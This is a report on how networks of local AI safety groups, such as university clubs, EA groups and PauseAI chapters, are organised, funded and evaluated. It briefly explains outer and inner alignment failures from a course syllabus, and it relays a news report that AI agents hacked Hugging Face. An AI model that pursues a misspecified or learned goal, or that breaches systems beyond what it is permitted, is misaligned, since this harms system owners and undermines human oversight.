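# How networks of local AI safety groups are built and coordinate without central control

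## The groups and how their networks are structured

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Companies, charities and government institutes do much of the work, but the field also includes student clubs, city meetups, national associations and protest chapters, most of which rely on volunteers. Many of these groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. Its members came to see AI as one of the most serious risks. In this report, a local group is a club or circle in one university, city or country whose members meet and work on a shared mission. Groups that share aims, people, information or money form a network, whether or not an organization directs them.

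No central body directs the network of local AI safety groups. Anyone can start a group, and no one has the power to admit members to the network or expel them from it. Still, the groups read many of the same texts, apply to a small number of funders and attend one another's events. People in the network have argued for years over how much central direction it needs.

### The kinds of group

EA local groups are the most common kind. Students and young professionals join them to work out what to do with their careers and money, and AI is one cause among several, alongside global poverty and animal welfare. *All Groups*, the directory on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists groups in cities including Los Angeles, Basel, Bangalore and Brisbane. *Types of groups*, a guide for organisers, recommends that university groups run "fellowships", which are introductory courses on EA ideas.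 National groups serve people across a country. EA Norway, one such group, is more formal than most. Its members pay a yearly fee, and their general assembly elects the board.

The last full count of effective altruism (EA) groups was in December 2022, when 309 active groups responded to a census by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports them. CEA estimated that about 63 more had not responded. Of the 309, 150 were university groups, 53 were city groups, 40 were national groups and 25 were combined city and university groups. A hand count of the public directory in 2026 found 284 EA groups, but an unknown share were dormant, and some active groups had never listed themselves. CEA was supporting 72 university groups that year. The total number of groups has probably not grown since the census and may well have shrunk.

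AI safety university groups have a narrower purpose. Students join to learn about risks from AI and to find a way into research or policy jobs, so these clubs mostly do field-building, which means bringing people into the field rather than doing the research itself. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) is one of the best known. According to *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, an appeal for student founders from the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, MAIA and its counterparts at Harvard and Berkeley began as paper-reading groups and became some of the field's strongest sources of recruits. The same project found in July 2026 that only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States had such a group. No comparable figure exists for the rest of the world. Kairos, an organisation that funds and mentors student organisers, supports more than 100 of them each semester, though several may belong to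 the same club.

City and national AI safety groups include people who are not students. According to the directory *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), AI Safety Tokyo, the main such community in Japan, holds a monthly *benkyōkai*, or study group, on recent research, and its counterpart in Toronto adds debates and practical coding. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* announced a map of more than 100 in-person AI safety communities worldwide. This count overlaps with the other counts, since the directory lists student clubs and PauseAI as well as study groups.

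The last kind of group is the protest chapter, and PauseAI is the main example. A chapter is a local or national group that carries the name of a larger organisation. PauseAI's chapters campaign for a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, and joining takes no technical background. PauseAI US asks volunteer leaders for 5 to 15 hours a week of recruiting, petitioning, lobbying and talking to local media, according to the recruitment notice *Local Group Leader*, which puts the number of American cities with an active group at 20. *Pull the plug*, a Guardian report from October 2026 reposted by Formosa Deportiva, describes PauseAI as a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries.

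### From meetups to marches

The earliest of these groups formed around LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its readers began meeting in person in various cities, and people still call these gatherings rationalist meetups. Also in 2009, a group at Oxford founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and student chapters followed at other universities. EA groups spread through the 2010s, and their growth then sped up. CEA put their net growth at 19 per cent in 2020–2021 and 31 per cent in 2021–2022.

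For most of that time, students worried about AI went to the EA club. Separate AI safety clubs multiplied only in the early 2020s. *AI Safety University Groups*, an essay from that period, argued for them on the grounds that most students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety, and few organisers were teaching it in any depth. It counted more than 80 EA university groups but only 16 for AI safety. Other sources gave higher figures for both. CEA's census found nearly twice as many EA university groups, and a commenter on plex's *AISafety.community*, an early directory of the field, offered a private list of about 40 AI safety university groups. Most of the groups on that list had no public presence online, so a count based on public pages would have missed them.

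*A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces the protest group PauseAI to Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur who founded it in 2023 after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Its first action was a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By May 2024 PauseAI was organising protests in thirteen countries ahead of an international AI summit in Seoul. The leaders of its American and British branches, Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller, both came from the EA and AI safety communities, though Elmore has since become critical of them.

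The protest movement's membership broadened from late 2025. Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain. The group wants citizens' assemblies with the legal power to decide how AI develops, and its *About Us* page focuses on jobs, communities and the environment and never mentions extinction. In February 2026 it marched through London with PauseAI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. In July a coalition led about 350 people past the San Francisco offices of three AI companies. According to rf-news' *San Francisco*, the coalition included PauseAI, the more militant Stop AI and four other groups.

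Recruitment then jumped. Formosa Deportiva reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. It also reports 681 sign-ups in the week in September when researcher Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 20 October campaigners held a national walkout in the United States. Irreplaceable's page for the event, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 22 partner organisations, most of which exist for some other purpose, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. Pull the Plug has called a further march for 5 December, which its *Let People Control AI* describes as open to "any and all organisations and individuals" with concerns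 about AI.

### Segmentary, polycentric, integrated

A sprawl like this can look like a failure to organise. In 1970 the anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine argued in *People, Power, Change* that it is a form of organisation in its own right. They had done fieldwork among Pentecostal churches and Black Power activists, two movements with almost nothing in common in their beliefs, and found the same shape in both: a segmentary, polycentric, integrated network. (They first wrote "polycephalous", many-headed; Gerlach later preferred "polycentric".)

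*Segmentary* means that the movement consists of many separate groups that can each survive without the others, and that divide, merge, multiply and die out. Gerlach and Hine saw splits over doctrine, tactics and personal rivalry as an ordinary way for a movement to grow. The AI groups behave much like this. AI safety clubs grew up alongside EA clubs and drew on the same students. Stop AI's two founders started it in 2024 because, according to PauseAI, PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal protests. There are mergers too. Kairos has taken over a large research training programme and a series of career workshops, both started by other people.

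*Polycentric* means having several leaders or centres of influence, often temporary and sometimes at odds, none of which can decide for the whole movement. CEA influences EA groups, Kairos influences AI safety students and PauseAI Global influences its chapters, but none of them can give orders to the group Pull the Plug. The centres sometimes clash. In February 2025, a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an EA conference to abuse the speaker. ControlAI, a professional campaign that lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations, devotes over 500 words of its published plan, by Transformer's count, to criticising the field's largest funder.

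*Integrated* means that members who belong to two groups, travelling speakers, joint events, common reading and a shared opponent connect the segments into a network. AI Safety Collab (2025), for example, invited independent local groups to run the same eight-week course over one summer and supplied the curriculum, facilitator training, templates and coordination calls. Groups that preferred their own syllabus could decline.

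The model fits the EA and AI safety groups closely. It fits the protest coalitions of 2026 less well, because Gerlach and Hine emphasised shared core beliefs, and marchers who fear extinction share few beliefs with marchers who object to data centres or the loss of artists' income. Lurken argues that nobody has to choose between the two sets of concerns. That may be enough for a march, but it is a weaker bond than the one Gerlach and Hine described. The model also describes a movement as having many centres without specifying how unequal they are, and this inequality matters when one centre funds most of the others.

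### How centralised is effective altruism?

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, took up that question in 2023. Because a movement can be centralised in one respect and decentralised in another, he separated five dimensions of centralisation and gave EA a rough position on each.

| Dimension | What it covers | EA in 2023, according to MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | How far a few people determine what the whole does, and whether they control its money | In the middle |
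| Ownership | Whether anyone legally owns the name, the brand or the ideas | Very decentralised |
| Membership | How hard it is to enter or leave, and how sharply anyone can draw the boundary | Fairly decentralised |
| Information flow | Whether information runs only downward from decision-makers, or also upward and sideways | Fairly decentralised |
| Culture | Whether people feel free to act on their own judgement or feel they ought to defer | In the middle |

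Effective altruism is decentralised in some ways and centralised in others. No one holds a trademark on the name or acts as the movement's chief executive, and several organisations that set up in open competition with established ones received money and encouragement for it. But one funder supplied about 70 per cent of the money for building the movement, and Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities, housed most of the projects that spent it. About thirty senior people also usually met once a year. MacAskill likened the movement's structure to that of Protestantism or a typical social movement, and considered it much looser than that of the Scouts or a fast-food franchise.

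He concluded that EA had "the worst of both worlds". Many people took it for a single organisation, so the conduct of any part reflected on the whole, but it lacked a single organisation's clear decision-making. The misperception also did damage inside EA, because members who noticed a gap assumed that someone at the centre was dealing with it. The protest groups now have a similar problem. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, the extremism scholar Mauro Lubrano warned in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that it is easy to conflate groups that want regulation with groups that want to destroy technology by force.

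MacAskill leaned, with much hesitation, towards making EA less centralised. He worried that a strong centre would entrench the founders' mistakes, and he valued competition between organisations. Above all, he doubted that anyone could centralise EA further, since a central body could withhold invitations and grants but could not stop people from calling their project EA. The two opposing considerations he found strongest were the need to deal with people who do harm, and the fact that a centralised movement can decentralise later more easily than the reverse. He wanted something like an academic field, where journals, job boards and conferences serve everyone without controlling them.

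Michael Plant, another philosopher in the movement, replied that he accepted MacAskill's description but could not see how the conclusion followed from it. One organisation had most of the money and a second ran the central structures. All seventeen senior figures MacAskill had named, himself included, had held a post at one or the other, in a movement Plant put at perhaps 10,000 people. On a scale where 10 means that one person has all the power, Plant gave EA about 8, against 2 or 3 for environmentalism or feminism. He thought a very small group was in charge in practice, although nobody was legally, and that decision-making power mattered most because the other dimensions follow from it. He added that EA had no democratic elements to spread that power.

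Others in the discussion objected that Plant was treating funding decisions as the only decisions. They said that EA had many small organisations that wrote their own strategies, and that, as far as they could tell, the main funder did not threaten to cut off groups that displeased it. One pointed to EA Norway's elected board as a democratic element. Plant called it the exception that proves the rule, and others then named a Czech group with a similar constitution and, less certainly, German and Swiss ones. The dispute is over whether a funder's power counts as centralisation if the funder seldom uses it. Plant has the stronger argument on one point, because an organisation that depends on a single funder has reason to guess what the funder wants, even if the funder never threatens it. This dependence makes EA centralised in its funding, but it does not refute MacAskill's positions on ownership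 and membership.

In a different reply, one participant agreed that EA sat in the middle but denied that this was the worst place to be. They said that EA organisations competed for staff, which pushed them to improve, but also shared research and working methods as if they were one body. They also said that people got quick feedback through close personal ties and needed no permission to start something new. Another participant suspected that this odd combination explained EA's success, and wondered how long it could last as the community grew. The point is sound but limited, because MacAskill's complaint was largely that outsiders and newcomers misread the structure, and a movement can correct that misreading without moving from the middle. The participants were all insiders giving their impressions, and none had measured anything.

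Since 2023, some parts of the network have become less centralised and others more so. At the end of that year, Effective Ventures announced that it would spin off all its projects and close, whereas MacAskill had guessed that about half of them would leave. CEA's audience shrank for two years before recovering. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with its programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. The protest groups have added centres independent of EA, some with their own money. AI safety student groups, however, have become more centralised. In July 2025 Kairos took over paying their organisers from Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, and Kairos is itself funded largely by Open Philanthropy's grants. It is now hiring regional organisers and building a shared database of promising people for the whole field, with the consent of those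 listed. On MacAskill's scheme, these changes make decision-making and information flow more centralised, while ownership and membership stay as open as before.

### Loose association, federation and tight coordination

Five dimensions are too many to carry through every comparison, and most real networks cluster in three regions of the space they define.

In a *loose association*, groups share aims and information, but no body can make decisions that bind them. The local groups that ran the AI Safety Collab course worked this way, as did the organisations behind the San Francisco march, as far as outsiders can tell. In a *federation*, groups keep their own leaders and legal bodies but accept some common rules and a coordinating centre. PauseAI is the nearest example. According to *National Groups*, it expects each national group to follow the common strategy and adapt it to its country.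 In the 2023 debate, a co-director of EA Netherlands, speaking for himself, proposed a federation for EA, which nobody has built. National associations would send delegates to a general assembly, and the resulting body would replace much of CEA. In *tight coordination*, a centre, or a joint decision that binds everyone, determines what the groups do. None of the large networks described here works this way in all its activities, though a single campaign such as ControlAI does so internally.

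These categories are not sharply divided, and a group can belong to different ones for different purposes. Kairos may pay a student club's organisers, while the club borrows its syllabus from a course it is free to drop and chooses its name without asking anyone. The club is fully independent in law, but how independent it is in practice depends on whether it could find the money elsewhere.

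## What a local group does and what it achieves

A university AI safety group follows the academic calendar. Its organisers recruit at the start of term, teach an introductory course, look for participants who might make a career of the subject, and try to help them get research experience, fellowships and jobs. Within a few years the organisers graduate and others have to take over.

### A year on campus

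In 2024 two students at the University of British Columbia (UBC) set out to get one to three people excited about AI safety. More than 50 came to the launch event, and 58 applied for the first course. The group's founders, Lucy and Josh, write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that department newsletters worked better than any other publicity. At a Georgia Tech hackathon, about half of the people who entered the AI safety track went on to take the local group's course or become engaged members, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*.

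Demand can exceed what volunteers are able to handle. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, which runs separate courses on technical research and on policy, published these figures for 2025–26:

| Course | Applied | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 |

In the autumn the organisers turned away about two in three applicants. They believe they lost several very good people because their selection is noisy and they had no room for more. Of the 94 people who applied for the autumn policy course, 38 were not students.

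The course is a reading group with a facilitator. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* lasts eight weeks and puts students in sections of about ten. The summer 2026 version starts with how neural networks work and how fast AI is improving, then turns to two ways a system's goals can go wrong. In an outer alignment failure, developers reward the wrong thing, so the system pursues what they measured and neglects what they wanted. In an inner alignment failure, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that also earned reward during training. Later meetings cover how such failures could cause harm, as well as technical remedies and policy. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) splits the material into two courses. Its *Summer AI safety intro fellowships in Boston and online* offered eight weeks on technical research and seven on policy, and AISST expects people on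 the technical course to know some machine learning already.

Few groups write a syllabus from scratch. In 2022 students at Harvard and MIT adapted a public one, AGI Safety Fundamentals. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how about 15 students who met weekly to read papers grew within three months into two organisations with about 130 people in 13 reading groups. The UBC group used an online textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, and many others draw on courses from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety online. A borrowed syllabus lets a few undergraduates teach the subject even when their university has no specialist in it, and gives students on unconnected campuses the same vocabulary.

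Keeping participants is harder. Georgia Tech's technical sections lost half their participants by the end of the course, though its policy sections kept 85 per cent. Many participants stopped doing the reading. The organisers now advise starting a technical section with 10 to 12 people to end with five or six. At UBC, participants read in silence for the first hour of each meeting and discussed the text in the second, over a free dinner. Attendance held up well, and the founders suspect the dinner was the reason.

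By the end of the course, organisers have a fair idea of which students are serious. Some groups then have a formal membership process. At MIT AI Alignment, for example, students apply to the board. Groups have fewer full members than course-takers. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard's team had 35 members, some of them from MIT, and that roughly 50 other students were taking the course. At Georgia Tech, leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers. Would-be organisers there do a two-week trial of real tasks, because the group learns more from how someone handles a spreadsheet or a late caterer than from an application form. Georgia Tech's organisers advise other groups to concentrate on a few exceptional people, because organisers have little time and one talk is rarely enough to change someone's career.

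The weakest part of a group's year is finding those people something to do next. Research needs mentors, and *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that no professor at Georgia Tech had taken an active interest in the subject. The group then recruited faculty mentors, and over 30 students answered its call for researchers. A year later it tried giving graduates of the course ready-made ideas and sorting them into teams. It expects two of the six projects to produce something publishable, both late. Lucy and Josh twice invited participants to do short projects. Nobody finished one the first time, and two people turned up the second time, in the week before final exams. Policy work on campus is often just more reading, as when about five people met each week to discuss legislation such as California's vetoed AI safety bill. Harvard is an exception in research.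 AISST (2024) counted more than 24 papers and policy works that its members released in one summer, but few universities have access to so many researchers.

Most groups therefore pass their best members on to other organisations. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said how applicants should build their skills. They named BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Many referrals come through personal contact. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, met the head of the research organisation Redwood at a student retreat, did MATS at Redwood and now works there. He told Asya Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of work at Coefficient Giving, that a conversation in a hot tub at the retreat had probably got him the job.

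A campaigning group plans its year around parliaments, company announcements and summits. Its volunteers organise petitions and marches, write letters, meet legislators and get press coverage. Someone can help for just an afternoon. The results are easier to see than a university group's, because anyone can count the people on a march, while a university group may wait years to learn what its members went on to do. But they are harder to interpret. A legislator who meets campaigners and later votes their way may have had other reasons, whereas a student who takes a job at a research institute has at least done what the organisers hoped.

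### Why small groups last, and when they don't

Much of the work in either kind of group is dull, such as booking rooms, ordering food and chasing people who said they would come. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard account of why anyone does such work for a common cause. When all members of a group will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped to obtain it, a member who contributes bears the whole burden of the contribution but gets only a share of the gain. If a member must give up time or money worth *C* to add *V* to the group's total benefit, and receives a fraction *F* of that addition, a self-interested member contributes only when *F* × *V* is greater than *C*.

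Suppose a contribution costs 50 and is worth 1,000 to the group. In a group of ten equal members, each gains 100, so any one of them comes out ahead by contributing even if the others do nothing. In a group of a thousand, each gains only 1, so no one has a reason to contribute, even though everyone would be far better off if everyone did. Olson added that people in a small group notice who is shirking and respond to social pressure. Large groups have to rely on compulsion or on selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive, such as the insurance a trade union offers its members. He also saw that a large organisation can recover some of the advantage of smallness by dividing itself into branches.

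An absence is more obvious in a shared room than in an online cohort, and experience at two universities supports this. Georgia Tech put about 40 people into cohorts that worked through a demanding programming course with help on request, and only two of them still work with the group. UBC taught similar material to 15 people who sat together for four hours every Thursday evening, and few dropped out. The comparison is rough because the students were different, and UBC's facilitator credited luck and the food for the low dropout rate.

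The argument fails when applied to the cause itself. Safer AI would benefit nearly everyone alive, so a student in a club of eight gets the same tiny share of the benefit as a marcher in a crowd of hundreds, and by Olson's reasoning neither should take part. Small size does help protect a more modest good, such as the group's next discussion, which one missing facilitator can ruin. People who join these groups also tend to care about strangers, and for a thorough altruist *F* is close to 1 whatever the size of the group. Olson thought his theory was less useful for explaining charitable and religious causes than economic lobbies.

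A large student body can even help a group get started. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in 1988 that some goods take the same resources to provide however many people enjoy them, and that a larger population is more likely to contain the few enthusiasts willing to provide them. The group at UBC needed four of the university's more than 60,000 students to begin.

University groups also offer a route to a paid career, a selective incentive that protest chapters mostly lack. This attracts people to the groups but also leads organisers to leave. Lucy and Josh advise organisers to be ready to put their own careers ahead of the group. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that most students who took Kairos's training for organisers have since pursued research jobs, although their experience suited them to building the field.

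### The survey behind the claim

Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, say that a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks found university groups to be "the single most common career influence". Supporters of these groups rely on this finding more than any other. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran the survey, and Bergal published its main results in 2026.

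In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal reports on her team's survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The survey asked them to list, without prompting, the four influences that mattered most to their current career path. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25 per cent) named a university group. The careers charity 80,000 Hours came next with 66 (20 per cent), then effective altruism conferences with 38 (12 per cent) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing with 37 (11 per cent). In all, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder was paying for.

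The claim is literally true, but three in four respondents did not put a university group among their top four. The ranking also depends on how the team sorted the answers, which Bergal calls somewhat subjective. The table pools all university clubs under "University group" but lists writers individually. Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander received 101 mentions in total. Some respondents must have named more than one of them, so fewer than 101 people did so, but a single category for "books and blogs" might well have come first.

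Bergal also acknowledges that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, and that respondents may have had their funder's grantees in mind because the funder was asking the questions. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when separate AI safety clubs were still rare, so many of the 82 were probably thinking of an EA club. The survey is therefore better evidence about EA clubs than about the AI safety clubs that are now spreading.

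A larger problem is that everyone in the sample had entered the field or was close to it. The survey can show that many people who stayed had been involved with a group, but not what fraction of a group's members go on to work in the field, or how many of the 82 would have entered it another way.

### Counting the alumni

More recent figures come from the organisations themselves. Kairos searched its records in 2026 and found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It used an AI agent to trace former participants, had staff check each match and counted only employers it considered aligned with its mission, so 80 is likely an undercount. But the figure combines student organisers with people from its much larger research training programme, and Kairos doesn't give the total number of participants, so readers can't calculate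 a rate. Kairos attributes a large fraction of the moves mainly to its own efforts, because many of these people had dealt with no other AI safety programme and their survey answers changed between the start and end of the programme they took.

Kairos also says that its most promising participants now take about five to nine months to start doing useful work, where it had once expected one to three years. People disagree about whether recruiting students is still worthwhile. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people starting now would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Someone replied that some students become useful in under a year. Kairos's estimate supports that reply, but only for the most promising participants, who make up roughly the top 30 per cent of student organisers.

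According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours argues that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10 per cent more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent is an assumption, chosen to look cautious. On the same page, 80,000 Hours estimates that the whole field had "over a thousand" full-time workers in 2025. Even allowing for growth since then and looser definitions of a safety job, a large part of the profession seems to have taken a BlueDot course. If nearly everyone who enters the field takes a course first, the number of graduates with safety jobs is weak evidence that the course led them there.

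The university groups report smaller numbers in more detail. Georgia Tech's group, having accepted over 150 people onto its courses, placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and jobs in what it calls an outlier year. Its organisers say that almost everyone who progressed far had shown interest in AI safety early on. The group may be good at spotting such people and would have done little for others, or these members may already have been heading towards this work.

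UBC's founders made the most direct attempt at measurement. They asked participants in the first and last sessions how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, while the median stayed at 3.5. Even that small rise may only reflect who left. If the 16 had all answered the first time and none had changed their minds, an average starting score of about 2.7 among the other six would explain the whole increase. Josh, who had expected strong arguments to be enough to redirect many students, took the result as evidence against his view. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group contributed to some of those decisions.

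None of these studies has a comparison group, though one would not be hard to arrange. The Georgia Tech group rejected about 164 applications in one autumn and believes its selection was noisy. It could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, then compare those it admitted with those it rejected two years later. That would give better evidence of the program's effect than any survey of successful alumni.

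### From placements to extra entrants

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between placing people in jobs and changing what they do. A group spends $40,000 in a year, and 12 of its alumni go on to jobs in AI safety. Its organisers estimate how likely each was to get such a job without the group.

| Alumni on arrival | Placed | Chance of entering anyway | Extra entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
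| Already planning a career in AI safety | 4 | 95% | 0.2 |
| Curious about it | 5 | 60% | 2.0 |
| Had never considered it | 3 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Total | 12 | | 4.6 |

Each placement cost about $3,300, but each extra entrant cost about $8,700. If the organisers overestimated their influence, and the curious had an 85 per cent chance of entering anyway and the newcomers 50 per cent, the extra entrants fall to 2.45 and the cost of each rises to about $16,300. If half of those took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the cost doubles again to nearly $33,000. The number of placements is the same throughout, so the tenfold difference in cost comes entirely from two guesses that groups seldom publish: how likely participants were to enter the field anyway, and how many took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled.

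People disagree about the real value of the second guess. Lucy and Josh describe AI safety jobs as so competitive that students give up on them, which suggests that one entrant often displaces another. 80,000 Hours argues that hundreds may apply but few are suitable, so an additional strong candidate makes a large difference. Both could be right about different jobs. Some entrants would also have joined the field anyway, only later. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that friends in Oxford had perhaps sped her up by six months, which is a real benefit but much smaller than adding a whole career.

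Even $33,000 is less than a third of the lowest salary Kairos advertises for a generalist. A funder who is confident that the groups have a positive effect can therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about its size, though critics question whether the effect is positive.

### Steering newcomers

In August 2023 a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group published *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. He argued that university groups had poor habits of reasoning, that retreats could be manipulative and that paying student organisers might do harm. He wrote that the groups welcomed debate in principle but had already settled their conclusions, and assumed that newcomers who disagreed had misunderstood the evidence. He acknowledged that he knew groups elsewhere only through conversations with their organisers.

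*Bad omens in current community building* gives an example from an introductory course. The organisers presented the basic arguments in the first session and invited criticism. When a participant offered some, they thanked him but had no satisfying answer, and they built the rest of the course on the same claims. Organisers can easily do this without bad intent when the syllabus is fixed in advance, because the material for the second week is written for people who accepted the arguments in the first.

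On pay, the head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, speaking personally, said that organisers now had to ask for a stipend, that the centre held part of it back until the end of the semester, and that it was considering dropping stipends altogether. But the team head also said that, as a student organiser, they had been able to spend time on the group because the stipend replaced part-time jobs. 80,000 Hours responds to the wider criticism by saying that field-building mostly prompts people to think harder about their careers, that people tend to notice advice that does not suit them, and that one bad impression rarely puts anyone off for good. It concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey, so there is very little evidence for the last claim.

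Organisers can also say that they have never hidden their purpose. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* described the club from the start as a way to encourage undergraduates into technical AI safety careers. UBC's survey disappointed the group's founders, but it also counts against the charge of brainwashing, since the course barely changed people's intentions. Some of the groups' own advice, however, supports the critics. UBC's group had welcomed every kind of concern about AI, and its members kept asking to discuss bias and deepfakes when the founders wanted to discuss extinction. Lucy and Josh now suggest that a group with their priorities start small and expand only once a focus on large-scale risks is part of its culture. That is a sensible way to keep a club on its subject, but it also means that newcomers join a group whose members already agree on its priorities.

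Participants now risk more by moving into AI safety, and they bear most of the loss if the move fails. Kairos reports that more of them are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work in the field, and offers this as a sign of urgency. A commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. The reply was that the field needs operations staff, recruiters and policy people as well as researchers, and that able people often hold back out of self-doubt. It added that Kairos had worded some of its decision emails to nudge applicants towards other options.

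The other criticism is that groups supply talent to the companies they fear. A student who has spent a year learning how language models work is employable at any AI company, and safety jobs are scarce. In forum discussions, people have said they know graduates of AI safety programmes who could not find safety work, or did not want it, and went into making AI more capable. Jobs on a company's safety team are harder to judge, because those researchers may make a dangerous system safer or may help the company release it sooner. Some critics think the whole field has sped up AI development by advertising how powerful AI could become. 80,000 Hours accepts that people who believe most AI safety work is harmful have a valid reason not to recruit for it, but suggests they recruit for the parts they think are beneficial.

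Better records would narrow this disagreement, although most effects of a student group appear years after its members leave. Georgia Tech's list of placements includes Meta's alignment team and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The list omits the number of former members who took ordinary engineering jobs at AI companies.

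## How groups are started, funded and handed on

For years, the field mostly waited for students to come forward and start university groups. Chin and Rodskog, who each founded a group before setting up the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, describe how unusual those students had to be. A founder had to know about AI safety without a campus club to teach it, and to have heard on a forum or at a conference that founders could get help. She also had to become "the AI safety person" on campus and speak in public about a subject she was still learning, usually alone. Organising takes a lot of time at first, and the students best suited to it tend to have other ambitious plans.

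### Finding a founder

The Seeding Initiative, launched in July 2026 with money from Kairos, looks for people who could start groups at universities without one. Its organisers assume that these universities already have capable founders who have never considered starting one or don't know that help exists. The team searches LinkedIn, Reddit and AI safety chat servers, and asks everyone it knows for names. It wants introductions even to students with no interest in AI, since they can post on campus mailing lists or suggest a classmate.

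The team holds a 20-minute call with each promising student and judges whether they share its aims, know the subject, take initiative and have the time. It then helps the student find co-founders, build a website, plan the first months and apply to the Pathfinder Fellowship, Kairos's programme for student organisers. It is also willing to lend a few groups organisers, from its own staff or volunteers from other clubs, to do some of the work in the first autumn.

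The priority list has 36 American universities and colleges, from Duke and New York University to small colleges such as Grinnell. The approach isn't entirely new, since one of the project's advisers, Tzu Kit Chan, has seeded or mentored more than 50 university groups. But Chin and Rodskog don't say how many of those groups still meet. A founder persuaded by a recruiter also may not stay as long as one who volunteered.

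Starting a PauseAI campaign group in Germany takes less knowledge than being a student facilitator, and the founder has experienced help at the first event. PauseAI finds a willing leader among its volunteers or in a local EA or AI safety group. A volunteer who works full-time on local groups then plans a first event with the newcomers, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers. After that, the group joins a monthly call, and the national chapter suggests meeting topics if the group wants them.

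Some movements grow with little outside funding or recruitment. Common Dreams' *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement* (2026), an opinion piece from the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive climate activism, counts 833 active groups opposing data centres across 49 American states. These groups formed with almost no institutional money. Their members had planning hearings to attend and electricity bills to worry about. Students who fear what AI may do in five years have nothing so immediate to act on, which may be why AI safety clubs need recruiters.

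### The first grant and the first term

Pathfinder takes students who help lead a university AI safety group or plan to found one. According to Topaz's call for applications on the EA Forum, they can live anywhere, and their group can focus on technical research, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. They need a strong interest in AI safety and enough knowledge to explain the main risks to a beginner. Mentors should normally have spent at least a year organising a university group. Topaz calls the fellowship selective but gives no acceptance rate.

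Under the terms Kairos announced in 2025, each group gets $500 to start with, and the fellow then draws up a longer budget with the mentor's help. The money pays for things like meals and rooms. The terms also include a stipend for some graduate students' time, but not for undergraduates. Experienced organisers who don't need a mentor can apply at any time of year for a separate support grant, for instance to top up the budget for a hackathon.

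A new club is seldom a legal entity, so the charity BERI (the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative) acts as its fiscal sponsor. BERI holds the club's money, and the organiser pays with a card that has a spending limit. Kairos expected this to be quicker than sending grants to students' bank accounts, to simplify the students' taxes and to make spending easier to track. The money also stays with the club when the organiser graduates.

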